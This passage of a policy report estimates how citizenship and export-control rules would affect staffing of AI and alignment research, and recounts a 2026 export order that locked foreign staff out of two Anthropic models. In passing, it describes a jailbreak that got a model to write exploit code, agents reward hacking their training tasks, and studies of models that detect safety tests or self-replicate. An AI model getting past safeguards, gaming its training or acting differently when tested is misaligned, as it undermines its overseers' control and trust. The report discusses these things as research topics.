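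These figures show demand for foreign staff, but they are not a count of foreign researchers at the labs. An employer must get one of these applications certified before it can petition for an H-1B, and it may need a new one to renew a visa or hire a visa holder from another company. Some of the 63 may already have been OpenAI employees, and some may not do research. The data do not give nationalities, and part of the increase must be due to both companies' rapid growth. The numbers are also small compared with those at Meta, which employs far more people and received approval for around 6,300 H-1Bs in 2025, according to Metz and Tan.

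The green card change of May 2026 could matter more for citizenship rules, because it affects how quickly a foreign person becomes a US person. More than half of new green card holders each year are approved without leaving the country, through a procedure called adjustment of status, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Green Card Policy Shuns Decades of Legal Immigration Norms*. The alternative is to apply at a US consulate abroad. On 21 May, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides adjustment applications, sent its officers a memo. *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace* (2026) tells them to treat adjustment as "extraordinary" relief and to weigh an applicant's whole record before granting it.

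USCIS's public announcement the next day, *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Will Grant ‘Adjustment of Status’ Only in Extraordinary Circumstances* (2026), was much blunter than the memo. It said that anyone in the country temporarily who wants a green card must go home to apply, except in extraordinary circumstances. Taken literally, that would send thousands of lab employees abroad for an interview, with no guarantee that they could return. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers are already wary of leaving the country for fear that officials will not let them back in.

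The memo itself gives lab staff more protection because it recognises "dual intent" visas such as the H-1B, whose holders may seek permanent residence while in the country temporarily. Applying for a green card does not count against them, although holding the visa isn't enough by itself to win approval. Student visas do not have dual intent, so a recent graduate on practical training is more exposed than a colleague with an H-1B.

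A week later, the Department of Homeland Security said the memo was no major change and that officers would decide who had to go abroad, according to a New York Times report of 29 May cited in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS directs green card applicants to undergo adjustment of status* (2026). In *Shifting the Balance*, the employment lawyers Zaman, Buchanan and Lopez expect officers to keep approving applicants who bring an economic benefit or serve the national interest. That description fits most researchers at a frontier lab, so the effect on them may be small. But it now depends more on individual officers' judgment, and the government could slow down green cards for Chinese AI researchers without a new law.

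### How many are still foreign nationals?

CSET's studies tracked where researchers live and work, but not their immigration status after five or ten years. The shares in the table below are therefore assumptions based on the waiting times above, with allowance for people who use a faster category, marry a citizen or choose never to naturalize. On that last group, CSET cites a survey finding that about 74% of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship when eligible, which leaves a substantial minority with no settled plan to do either.

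Time is counted from a researcher's first job in the United States after finishing their studies. The last column gives the share who would be foreign persons under export law.

| First degree in | Years working in the US | Not a US citizen | Neither a citizen nor a green card holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Under 5 | 100% | 70–90% |
| China | 5 to 10 | 80–95% | 20–40% |
| China | Over 10 | 30–50% | 5–10% |
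| India | Under 5 | 100% | 80–95% |
| India | 5 to 10 | 90–100% | 50–85% |
| India | Over 10 | 60–80% | 25–50% |
| Other foreign countries | Under 5 | 100% | 50–75% |
| Other foreign countries | 5 to 10 | 60–85% | 10–25% |
| Other foreign countries | Over 10 | 30–50% | 5–10% |

The overall share also depends on how long these researchers have worked in the US. The low estimate assumes that 30% have worked there for under five years, 30% for five to ten years and 40% for longer, and uses the lower figure in each row. For China, this gives 30 + 24 + 12, or 66% who are not US citizens. The high estimate assumes a split of 60%, 25% and 15% and uses the higher figures, which gives 60 + 24 + 7.5, or about 91%.

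The same calculation gives these ranges for the other groups. The bottom row assumes that Indians are a quarter of the foreign-educated researchers who did not study in China, as they were among US-based NeurIPS authors in 2019.

| First degree in | Not a US citizen | Neither a citizen nor a green card holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 66–91% | 29–66% |
| India | 81–97% | 49–86% |
| Other foreign countries | 60–89% | 20–53% |
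| All foreign countries except China | 65–91% | 27–61% |

Between 65% and 90% of foreign-educated researchers working in the United States are probably still foreign nationals. The same range applies to the Chinese-educated and to everyone else as a group, because the long green card wait for Indians roughly offsets the short wait for Europeans and others. Between 30% and 65% of the Chinese-educated, and between 25% and 60% of the others, probably have no green card either. These ranges are wide to avoid false precision, since the cost of each rule depends directly on them. The National Science Foundation's Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which asks people with American doctorates about their citizenship, would be a natural source for testing them.

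For Chinese-educated researchers, "not a US citizen" is a close but inexact proxy for "PRC national". A few will have become Canadian or Singaporean, and a few were foreign students in China. The proxy also misses PRC nationals who took their first degree outside China.

Seniority matters most in the calculation. Most of the foreign researchers in CSET's group of 217 probably arrived before 2010, so the "over 10 years" rows describe them best, and a US-person rule would bar perhaps one in ten of those who came from China. The same rule would bar most of those hired straight from a doctorate in the past few years. It would therefore directly exclude fairly few candidates from a project that recruited only famous researchers, but many from a project that needed the younger people who write much of the code and run the experiments.

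All these ranges leave out students, who are included in the conference counts and are almost all on temporary visas. If 30% of the Chinese-educated authors in the United States are still studying, the share who are not US citizens rises to between 76% and 94%, and the share without a green card to between 50% and 76%. The lower ranges are better for estimating how many researchers a project would lose on its first day, and the higher ones for estimates based on the whole conference population.

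## How many alignment researchers would a citizenship rule touch?

The usual figures on AI talent cover researchers of every kind, and only a small minority of them work on alignment. A project that plans to use its lead for safety work needs to know how a citizenship rule would affect that minority. Alignment may draw more on Britain, Europe and North America than machine learning as a whole does, in which case barring PRC nationals would harm it less. But alignment work inside a frontier lab may also depend on the engineers who make the models more capable, in which case it would be harmed nearly as much. Both could be true, since alignment specialists could be mostly Western and still rely on non-Western engineers.

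### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety at 67 organisations, up from about 300 people in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety jobs. The author made an educated guess at each organisation's staff numbers from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

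The guess is probably too low for the frontier labs. It covers full-time safety teams, and the author acknowledged that many other lab employees may do some safety work. The author listed 30 people at Google DeepMind, while one commenter put its safety team at more than 40. Another commenter noted that each update had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current total might need to rise by 50–100%, which would make it 900 to 1,200 for 2025. The field had been growing by 21% a year, and another year at that rate would give between 700 and 1,500 people in 2026.

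Far more people publish on AI safety than work on it full time. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. The safety category covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but not fairness research or ordinary reliability work. Its share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or about 1,300 papers that year. NeurIPS had 4.4 authors for every paper in 2025, and at that ratio roughly 5,700 people co-authored a safety paper.

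Most of those 5,700 are probably machine learning researchers, many of them students, who wrote a safety paper alongside other work. They publish at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers and may well have similar backgrounds. The smaller group of full-time specialists could have quite different backgrounds.

### Where safety papers come from

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counts papers by the country of the authors' institutions. The table compares ETO's figures for safety papers, from *AI safety*, with its figures for all AI papers, both for 2019 to 2024. "Top-cited" means the 10% of papers with the most citations in each year.

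| Country of institution | All AI papers | Safety papers | Top-cited AI papers | Top-cited safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 14% | 21% | 24% | 30% |
| China | 25% | 12% | 33% | 16% |
| India | 10% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Britain | 4% | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Germany | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Canada | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

China's share of safety papers is about half its share of AI papers. AI as a whole has almost 1.8 Chinese papers for every American one, while safety has about 1.7 American papers for every Chinese one.

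The figures give much less support to the idea that safety research looks more British or European than AI research as a whole. Britain's overall share is the same in both fields, and its share of top-cited papers is lower in safety. Germany's and Canada's overall shares are each about a percentage point higher in safety, but their shares of top-cited papers are no higher. Of the countries in the table, only the United States has a clearly larger share of safety research than of AI research.

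China is also catching up. The number of Chinese safety papers grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American papers. If both grew at a steady rate, annual Chinese output rose from about 30% of the American level to about 85% in five years. Tsinghua now has more top-cited safety papers than any other institution, with 145 compared with Carnegie Mellon's 126, although Carnegie Mellon's average more than twice as many citations.

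The size of the American lead is hard to determine. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, put the American share at 30% of safety papers and 44% of top-cited ones. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, put the top-cited share at 58%. The two most recent periods share five of their six years, so a fall from 44% to 30% is too big to be a real change in who writes the papers. ETO may have changed how it identifies papers or institutions. China's overall share was 12% every time, but the database omits papers published only in Chinese.

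ETO's notes refer to "author nationality", but the figures record where the authors' institutions are, so a PRC national at Berkeley counts towards the American total. The American 21% could therefore contain almost any proportion of Chinese citizens. This is a serious limitation for a US-led project, which would recruit mainly from people already in the country.

### Alignment, content safety and bias

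ETO chose a very broad definition and trained a model to find papers on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. Much of that research has little to do with alignment.

Much of the AI safety research in China concerns content safety, which means stopping a model from producing harmful or forbidden material. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argued that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI. A paper on keeping a chatbot away from banned political topics could count as safety research under a broad definition, but it would not help anyone discover whether a model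 is deceiving its developers.

Research on bias distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 1,145 authors of AI bias research in the United States and 241 in China. If ETO's safety category includes many bias papers, they inflate the American share relative to alignment research, while content safety papers inflate China's. ETO's totals do not show which effect is larger.

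A narrower count suggests that the number of safety papers depends heavily on the definition used. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, counts only research relevant to frontier models. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous six months. ETO's total averages 94 Chinese safety papers a month over six years in which output was rising fast. By Concordia's standard, no more than about one in six of ETO's Chinese safety papers dealt with frontier safety. The American papers may be just as mixed, so ETO's shares are weak evidence about alignment research in either country.

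### Alignment research in China

Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly even on the narrow definition. Concordia's latest report, released in July 2026, counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The report also identified 28 key research groups, compared with 11 in the 2024 edition. If each group has one or two senior people who set its direction, China has roughly 30 to 60 lead researchers in the field.

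Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. On a two-week visit described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the podcast's host found almost nothing like the American network of safety nonprofits. Most of the people doing this work are professors and students on ordinary academic careers. One professor who had published extensively on safety was surprised to hear that Americans discuss over lunch how likely they think a catastrophe is.

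Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to roughly one paper in ten, more than any other contributor. The government backs it, and IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes its main aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs, with safety secondary. It has still produced safety benchmarks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in July 2025 the lab worked with Concordia on a plan for managing frontier risks and released results from its own risk tests. Its director, Zhou Bowen, says capability and safety should improve at the same rate, an idea known in China as the "45-degree line".

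Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub at its College of AI in July 2026. Speakers at the launch said they hoped it would become like Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two shared workspaces for safety researchers. They want to send students abroad and host foreign researchers in Beijing. A nationality rule in the United States or Britain could bar those students from some of the places they would hope to go.

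An alignment group at Peking University developed a widely used training method that scores a model's helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether models can copy themselves without human help, and whether they behave differently when they recognise a safety test. Other groups' work is closer to conventional computer security. In spring 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, Tsinghua and the company Ant Group published a security framework for the AI agent OpenClaw, and researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities helped find and patch a flaw in it.

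China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. In February 2025, several institutions launched CnAISDA, a network that Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's "self-described counterpart" to the safety institutes elsewhere. Companies also do some safety work. An October 2026 brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covers a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from gaming their training tasks.

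The podcast's host guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. China publishes more than they do if the true number is 50, but about a sixth of the combined total if it is 300. That range is too wide to tell whether China is less important in alignment than in machine learning generally.

Chinese papers on deception, on models that detect when they are being tested and on the internal workings of safety training closely resemble Western ones, and often cite them. A joint project could probably employ Chinese researchers without much retraining. A US-led or allied-only project would do without them, but its staff could still read what they publish. Chinese researchers might lose more, because they would have to study the risks of the most advanced models without access to those models.

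### How many are PRC nationals?

Paper counts cannot show how many alignment researchers a citizenship rule would affect, because they record researchers' institutions, not their citizenship. MATS, one of the best-known training programmes, brings newcomers to Berkeley and London to work with established alignment researchers, and has to know which newcomers need visas. A breakdown of its scholars by citizenship, or a survey of working alignment researchers' citizenship, would be much better evidence than publications.

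Some government safety bodies already hire under citizenship rules. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the British civil service generally accepts British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, along with some Europeans who have settled in the country. An Indian or Singaporean with the right to work in Britain can normally apply, but an American or Chinese citizen normally needs an exception, which a minister can grant to someone with exceptional qualifications. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, and the US civil service reserves most of its permanent jobs for citizens. The British institute can therefore hire from more countries than a citizens-only rule would allow, although the list of eligible countries wasn't chosen with AI talent in mind.

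Of US-based NeurIPS authors in 2025, 36% earned their first degree in China, and probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths of such researchers are not US citizens. If alignment researchers had the same backgrounds, roughly 24% to 33% of those in the United States would be PRC nationals. If the Chinese share in alignment were half that in machine learning, as it is in ETO's figures for institutions, the range would be 12% to 16%. The share could be lower still at nonprofits that recruit through the social networks around Berkeley and London.

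If two-thirds of the 700 to 1,500 specialists work in the United States, a listed-country rule aimed at China would bar roughly 60 to 330 of them. Both the two-thirds and the halving are assumptions, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. But even 60 is a large number for a field this small, and some of those people will lead a line of research that few others understand.

If alignment does draw heavily on Britain and Europe, a ban on PRC nationals would harm it less, but a rule that admits only US persons would harm it more, because many of the Europeans are foreign persons too. The argument that a nationality rule would do alignment little harm because its researchers are Western therefore applies only to a rule that admits foreign Westerners.

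### Do alignment teams need the same engineers?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability made up 20% of AI companies' research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, compared with 14% of universities'. It divided the credit for each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each. The companies' safety and reliability research concentrated on alignment and on testing models. So a good part of the field already works for the companies that build the models.

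Alignment researchers probably depend on the capabilities researchers who work near them, though physical proximity alone doesn't prove it. To find out whether a training method makes a model deceptive, a researcher may have to train several versions of the model and compare them. That takes people who can keep a large training run going, build the tasks the model learns from and repair the software when it fails, which are the same skills used to make models more capable.

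Some safety methods change how the model is trained. In July 2026 AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published GRAM, a method that builds on gradient routing. In gradient routing, engineers confine what a model learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network, so that they can later switch off or remove that part. A developer could use GRAM to keep dangerous knowledge out of most users' reach. The alignment team could not on its own add it to a frontier model, because the engineers running the main training would have to build it in from the start. A Chinese team presented a similar idea the same month.

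DeepSeek's problem with reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well on a training task without doing what the task was meant to teach, is another example. Fixing this usually means redesigning the task or the scoring, which the engineers who wrote them are well placed to do. They also have a commercial reason to fix it, since an agent that cheats on coding tasks is a bad product. It would be hard to say whether an engineer who spends a month on this is doing alignment or capability work.

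Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and Redwood Research have all done influential safety work without training frontier models of their own. At the Tsinghua launch, Chinese researchers cited all four. Groups like these need access to strong models but can manage with a small engineering staff. Much research on the inner workings of models uses models that anyone can download. If most alignment research were like this, losing capability engineers would have little effect on it.

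A centralized project would probably mean that more alignment research had to happen on its secure site, with its own engineers. Under a plan that banned frontier training elsewhere, outside groups could study the newest models only with the project's permission, which it might refuse for fear of espionage.

In a hypothetical project with 60 alignment specialists and 240 other researchers and engineers, a listed-country rule bars 15% of the specialists and 30% of everyone else. The project loses nine specialists and 72 of the people who run the training and build the tools. If managers spread the shortage evenly, alignment teams get 30% less engineering help, and their largest experiments shrink by about as much. If managers protect the alignment teams, the loss to alignment is closer to 15% and capability work absorbs the rest. A project that put safety first could limit the damage this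 way, but it would lose more ground to its rivals and have less of a lead to use for safety work.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that alignment inside a frontier lab depends on the same engineers as the rest of its work. That evidence is about how the work is done, since labs do not publish their staff's citizenship and there is no head count to use. The evidence that Chinese researchers make up a smaller share of the alignment field comes mostly from a paper count that includes a great deal of other research and ignores citizenship. Their share may well be smaller at independent nonprofits. For a project's own staff, it would be safer to assume that a ban on PRC nationals would harm alignment nearly as much as the rest of the work.

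## How can US law bar a researcher by nationality, and what happened when it did?

No US law reserves AI research for citizens, but four sets of rules can keep a foreign researcher from particular work: export controls on civilian technology, stricter controls on arms, security clearance requirements, and access rules at the Department of Energy's laboratories. All four predate frontier AI, and they differ on whether a green card holder counts as foreign.

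In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. For two weeks, employees without US citizenship or a green card could not lawfully use the company's newest models.

### Export controls and arms rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Under their deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. That country is the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", a test quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A researcher born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. A green card holder is a US person and needs no licence.

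The rule matters only for technology that the government controls. Published research is exempt, and AI models have mostly stayed off the control list. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have added the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers that make them up after training). The Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the Biden rule. Until June 2026, a Chinese citizen on a work visa could normally help train a frontier model without a licence.

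When the rules require a licence, the employer has to apply separately for each person. The application includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be diverted, according to Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* in Just Security. The employee must stay off the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

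The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and the technical data behind them. Under these rules, it normally denies licence applications for Chinese nationals. It also considers every citizenship a person has ever held, so the Canadian researcher from Shanghai would still count as Chinese. But US permanent residents are US persons under these rules too, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can work with unclassified missile data that the department would normally withhold from a Canadian who is a former Chinese citizen.

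The arms rules are most likely to affect AI labs when the labs test models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who tries to get a model to help with a chemical weapon may succeed, and the answer could be controlled technical data, which a lab can't always know in advance. Khawam and Schnabel expect that labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some of these evaluations, though not from work with models in general. If so, the arms rules would mainly affect safety testing, which is already short of people.

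### Clearances and the national laboratories

A 1995 executive order allows only US citizens to see classified information, with narrow exceptions. Permanent residents cannot get a clearance. The Limited Access Authorization, which Harris and Harris want to expand, lets a non-citizen with rare expertise see some classified material, but nothing marked Top Secret. Naturalized citizens are eligible on the same terms as people born in the country, but investigators weigh relatives, property and loyalties abroad, so an American with parents in China can expect a longer inquiry and a higher chance of refusal.

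A government that classified its AI project would therefore limit it almost entirely to citizens, even if nobody had argued for that. Of the four routes, classification would exclude the most people and is the most likely to do so as a side effect of a decision about secrecy.

The Department of Energy's 17 laboratories also do a great deal of unclassified work, and they admit foreign nationals to it after screening. For this purpose the department generally counts green card holders as foreign nationals. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports the department's figures for Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year:

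- about 1,900 short visits
- about 1,300 long-term research assignments
- about 2,100 jobs
- more than 5,000 uses of the laboratories' shared research facilities, in person or remotely

These figures can count the same person more than once, because one physicist might use a facility several times a year. Two years earlier, the laboratories had given access to more than 8,000 citizens of China and Russia, about a fifth of all their foreign users, according to *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024).

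Congress has tried more than once to cut these numbers. In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted unanimously to bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the laboratories unless they had US permanent residence or a waiver. The House preferred a narrower ban that would have kept Chinese and Russian citizens out of the non-public parts of the national security laboratories. The Biden administration objected even to that, because it would limit contact with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of weapons. Congress put a version of the House ban into the defence law it passed that December.

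The wider ban is still a proposal. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025 to restrict access by nationals of adversary countries, and cited it in a letter to the Energy Secretary in June 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The table compares how the four routes treat three people who were all born in China.

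| Legal route | Chinese citizen on a visa | Chinese citizen with a green card | Naturalized US citizen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Needs a licence for controlled technology | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Arms rules | Needs a licence, with a policy of denial | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Security clearance | Not eligible | Not eligible | Eligible after vetting |
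| Energy Department laboratories | Needs approval; mostly barred from the weapons laboratories | Generally counts as a foreign national; the 2024 Senate bill would have made an exception | Counts as a citizen |

A private lab can decline to sponsor visas, but it normally cannot adopt a citizens-only rule on its own. Federal employment law forbids most employers to turn away refugees and most green card holders for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

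### June 2026, day by day

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one.

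Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any export of the models, including a deemed export, "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

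In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, Anthropic said the order covered its own foreign national employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on Sunday to lift the restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that senior Anthropic technical staff went to the Commerce Department the next day to negotiate. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the order's legal and factual basis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June.

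Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so for the next four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which had more. That would make little sense if officials were judging whom to trust with the technology. They seem to have been deciding how to release a product, and to have settled the staff's access as part of that decision.

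The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Spencer Fane, the company committed in return to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. None of these commitments mentions foreign staff, although the detailed terms are secret. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed about access by foreign nationals. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

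### "Foreign national" or "foreign person"?

Accounts of the order disagree about which employees it covered. Anthropic wrote "foreign national", which ordinarily means anyone who isn't a US citizen. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote of the company's "non-citizen employees". Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, said the order restricted the models to "US nationals". Lutnick's letter used "foreign person", which the export rules define to exclude permanent residents. The licence requirement therefore didn't apply to an Anthropic engineer with a Chinese passport and a green card, even though most of the press coverage would class that engineer as a foreign national.

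By the estimates given earlier, between a quarter and two-fifths of foreign-educated researchers in the United States fall into this gap, because they have a green card but not citizenship. A lab that followed the headlines would have excluded them for no legal reason, and might have broken employment law.

### Was the order legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds given in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

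The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence, effective immediately. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned specific buyers, while this one applied to every foreign person in the world.

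A provision about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for barring a British engineer in San Francisco. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration and found it absurd that the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China.

Critics also doubted that using a model is an export, since a user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release of it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law and suggests that the department did not already have that power.

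The Commerce Department could cite distillation in reply, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs do this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

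The House members asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identified the models as an emerging technology. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities. Anthropic found in its own tests that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit as Fable.

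Most of these objections protect customers much better than staff. Some researchers at a lab work directly with the weights, and Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users, but it would bar employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A government that wanted to remove foreign researchers from frontier AI could therefore write a narrower order than the June one and have a better chance of defending it in court.

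A narrower order would also be easier to obey. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the deemed-export element made compliance "completely impossible", because cloud services do not collect their users' nationalities. But labs have their employees' right-to-work documents, so a centralized project with no public users could apply a US-person rule from its first day.

No court ruled on the order. Legion, which makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down as beyond the government's statutory powers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the law firm's account is not neutral.

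The law seems no clearer as of December 2026, as the government appears not to have adopted a general rule on foreign employees' access to frontier models. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to new models, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that similar restrictions could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (October 2026).

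### Had officials wanted to bar foreign staff?

The order came in response to a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at Anthropic had leaked anything. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order covered foreign nationals mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, which would make the lockout of foreign staff a by-product.

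But according to Khawam and Schnabel, The Information reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order. The report's headline, *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, refers to fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account, adds that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere.

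These accounts are compatible, because the June letter could have been an improvised response to a security scare while some officials separately favoured a ban. If the report is right, people in Washington were discussing a US-person rule for every frontier lab well before anyone had set up a centralized project.

### What did the lockout do to research?

There is very little direct evidence of lost research. longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026) reposted a New York Times passage describing a confused workforce of roughly 3,000 people who still had few answers after six days. The employee messages quoted by the Times were about what to tell clients, whether the company could still go public and why the government had acted. None mentions a delayed experiment or a stalled project. Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),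 covers the safeguards in detail but does not mention lost research.

The repair of Fable's safeguards provides some indirect evidence. Rozenshtein had warned on 15 June that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That took under three weeks, and the company's foreign staff were locked out of both models for most of that time. Anthropic has not said who did the work. Perhaps enough of the safeguards team were US persons, or perhaps their foreign colleagues could do their share with older models. The work might also have gone faster with everyone on it.

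The better-documented loss was commercial. Anthropic withdrew a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That loss came from applying a nationality rule to a public service, so it is almost no evidence of how such a rule would affect a research team.

Foreign employees also lost much less than they would under a permanent rule. They kept their jobs, their colleagues and access to Claude Opus 4.8, and they had good reason to expect a settlement, since Rozenshtein reported within three days that both sides wanted one. Few people would turn down a job offer or move their family to another country over a ban that might end the following week. The most important effects on a project are that researchers leave or never apply, and these would take months or years to appear. Two weeks without a visible research crisis is therefore weak evidence that excluding foreign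 researchers does little harm.

The case is better evidence of how quickly a researcher's position can change. One letter cut off a lab's foreign staff in about 90 minutes, without a published rule or a hearing. A foreign researcher choosing between an American job and one elsewhere would reasonably take that into account.

### Vetting people by what they can reach

Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs keep their foreign staff and control access with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may use which controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used these plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

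The screening would depend on how much harm a person's access could do. They suggest three tiers:

- Most employees would get only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for biological, chemical, nuclear or hacking abilities, would get a review of their "substantive contacts". The term comes from the arms rules and covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.
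- The few who could copy the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get something close to a security clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. It would weigh foreign influence and financial vulnerability, as the government's own guidelines do.

Labs should also log what employees ask internal models and what the models return. Other industries record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Logging queries and responses would deter misuse and give the company a record if it had to report a violation.

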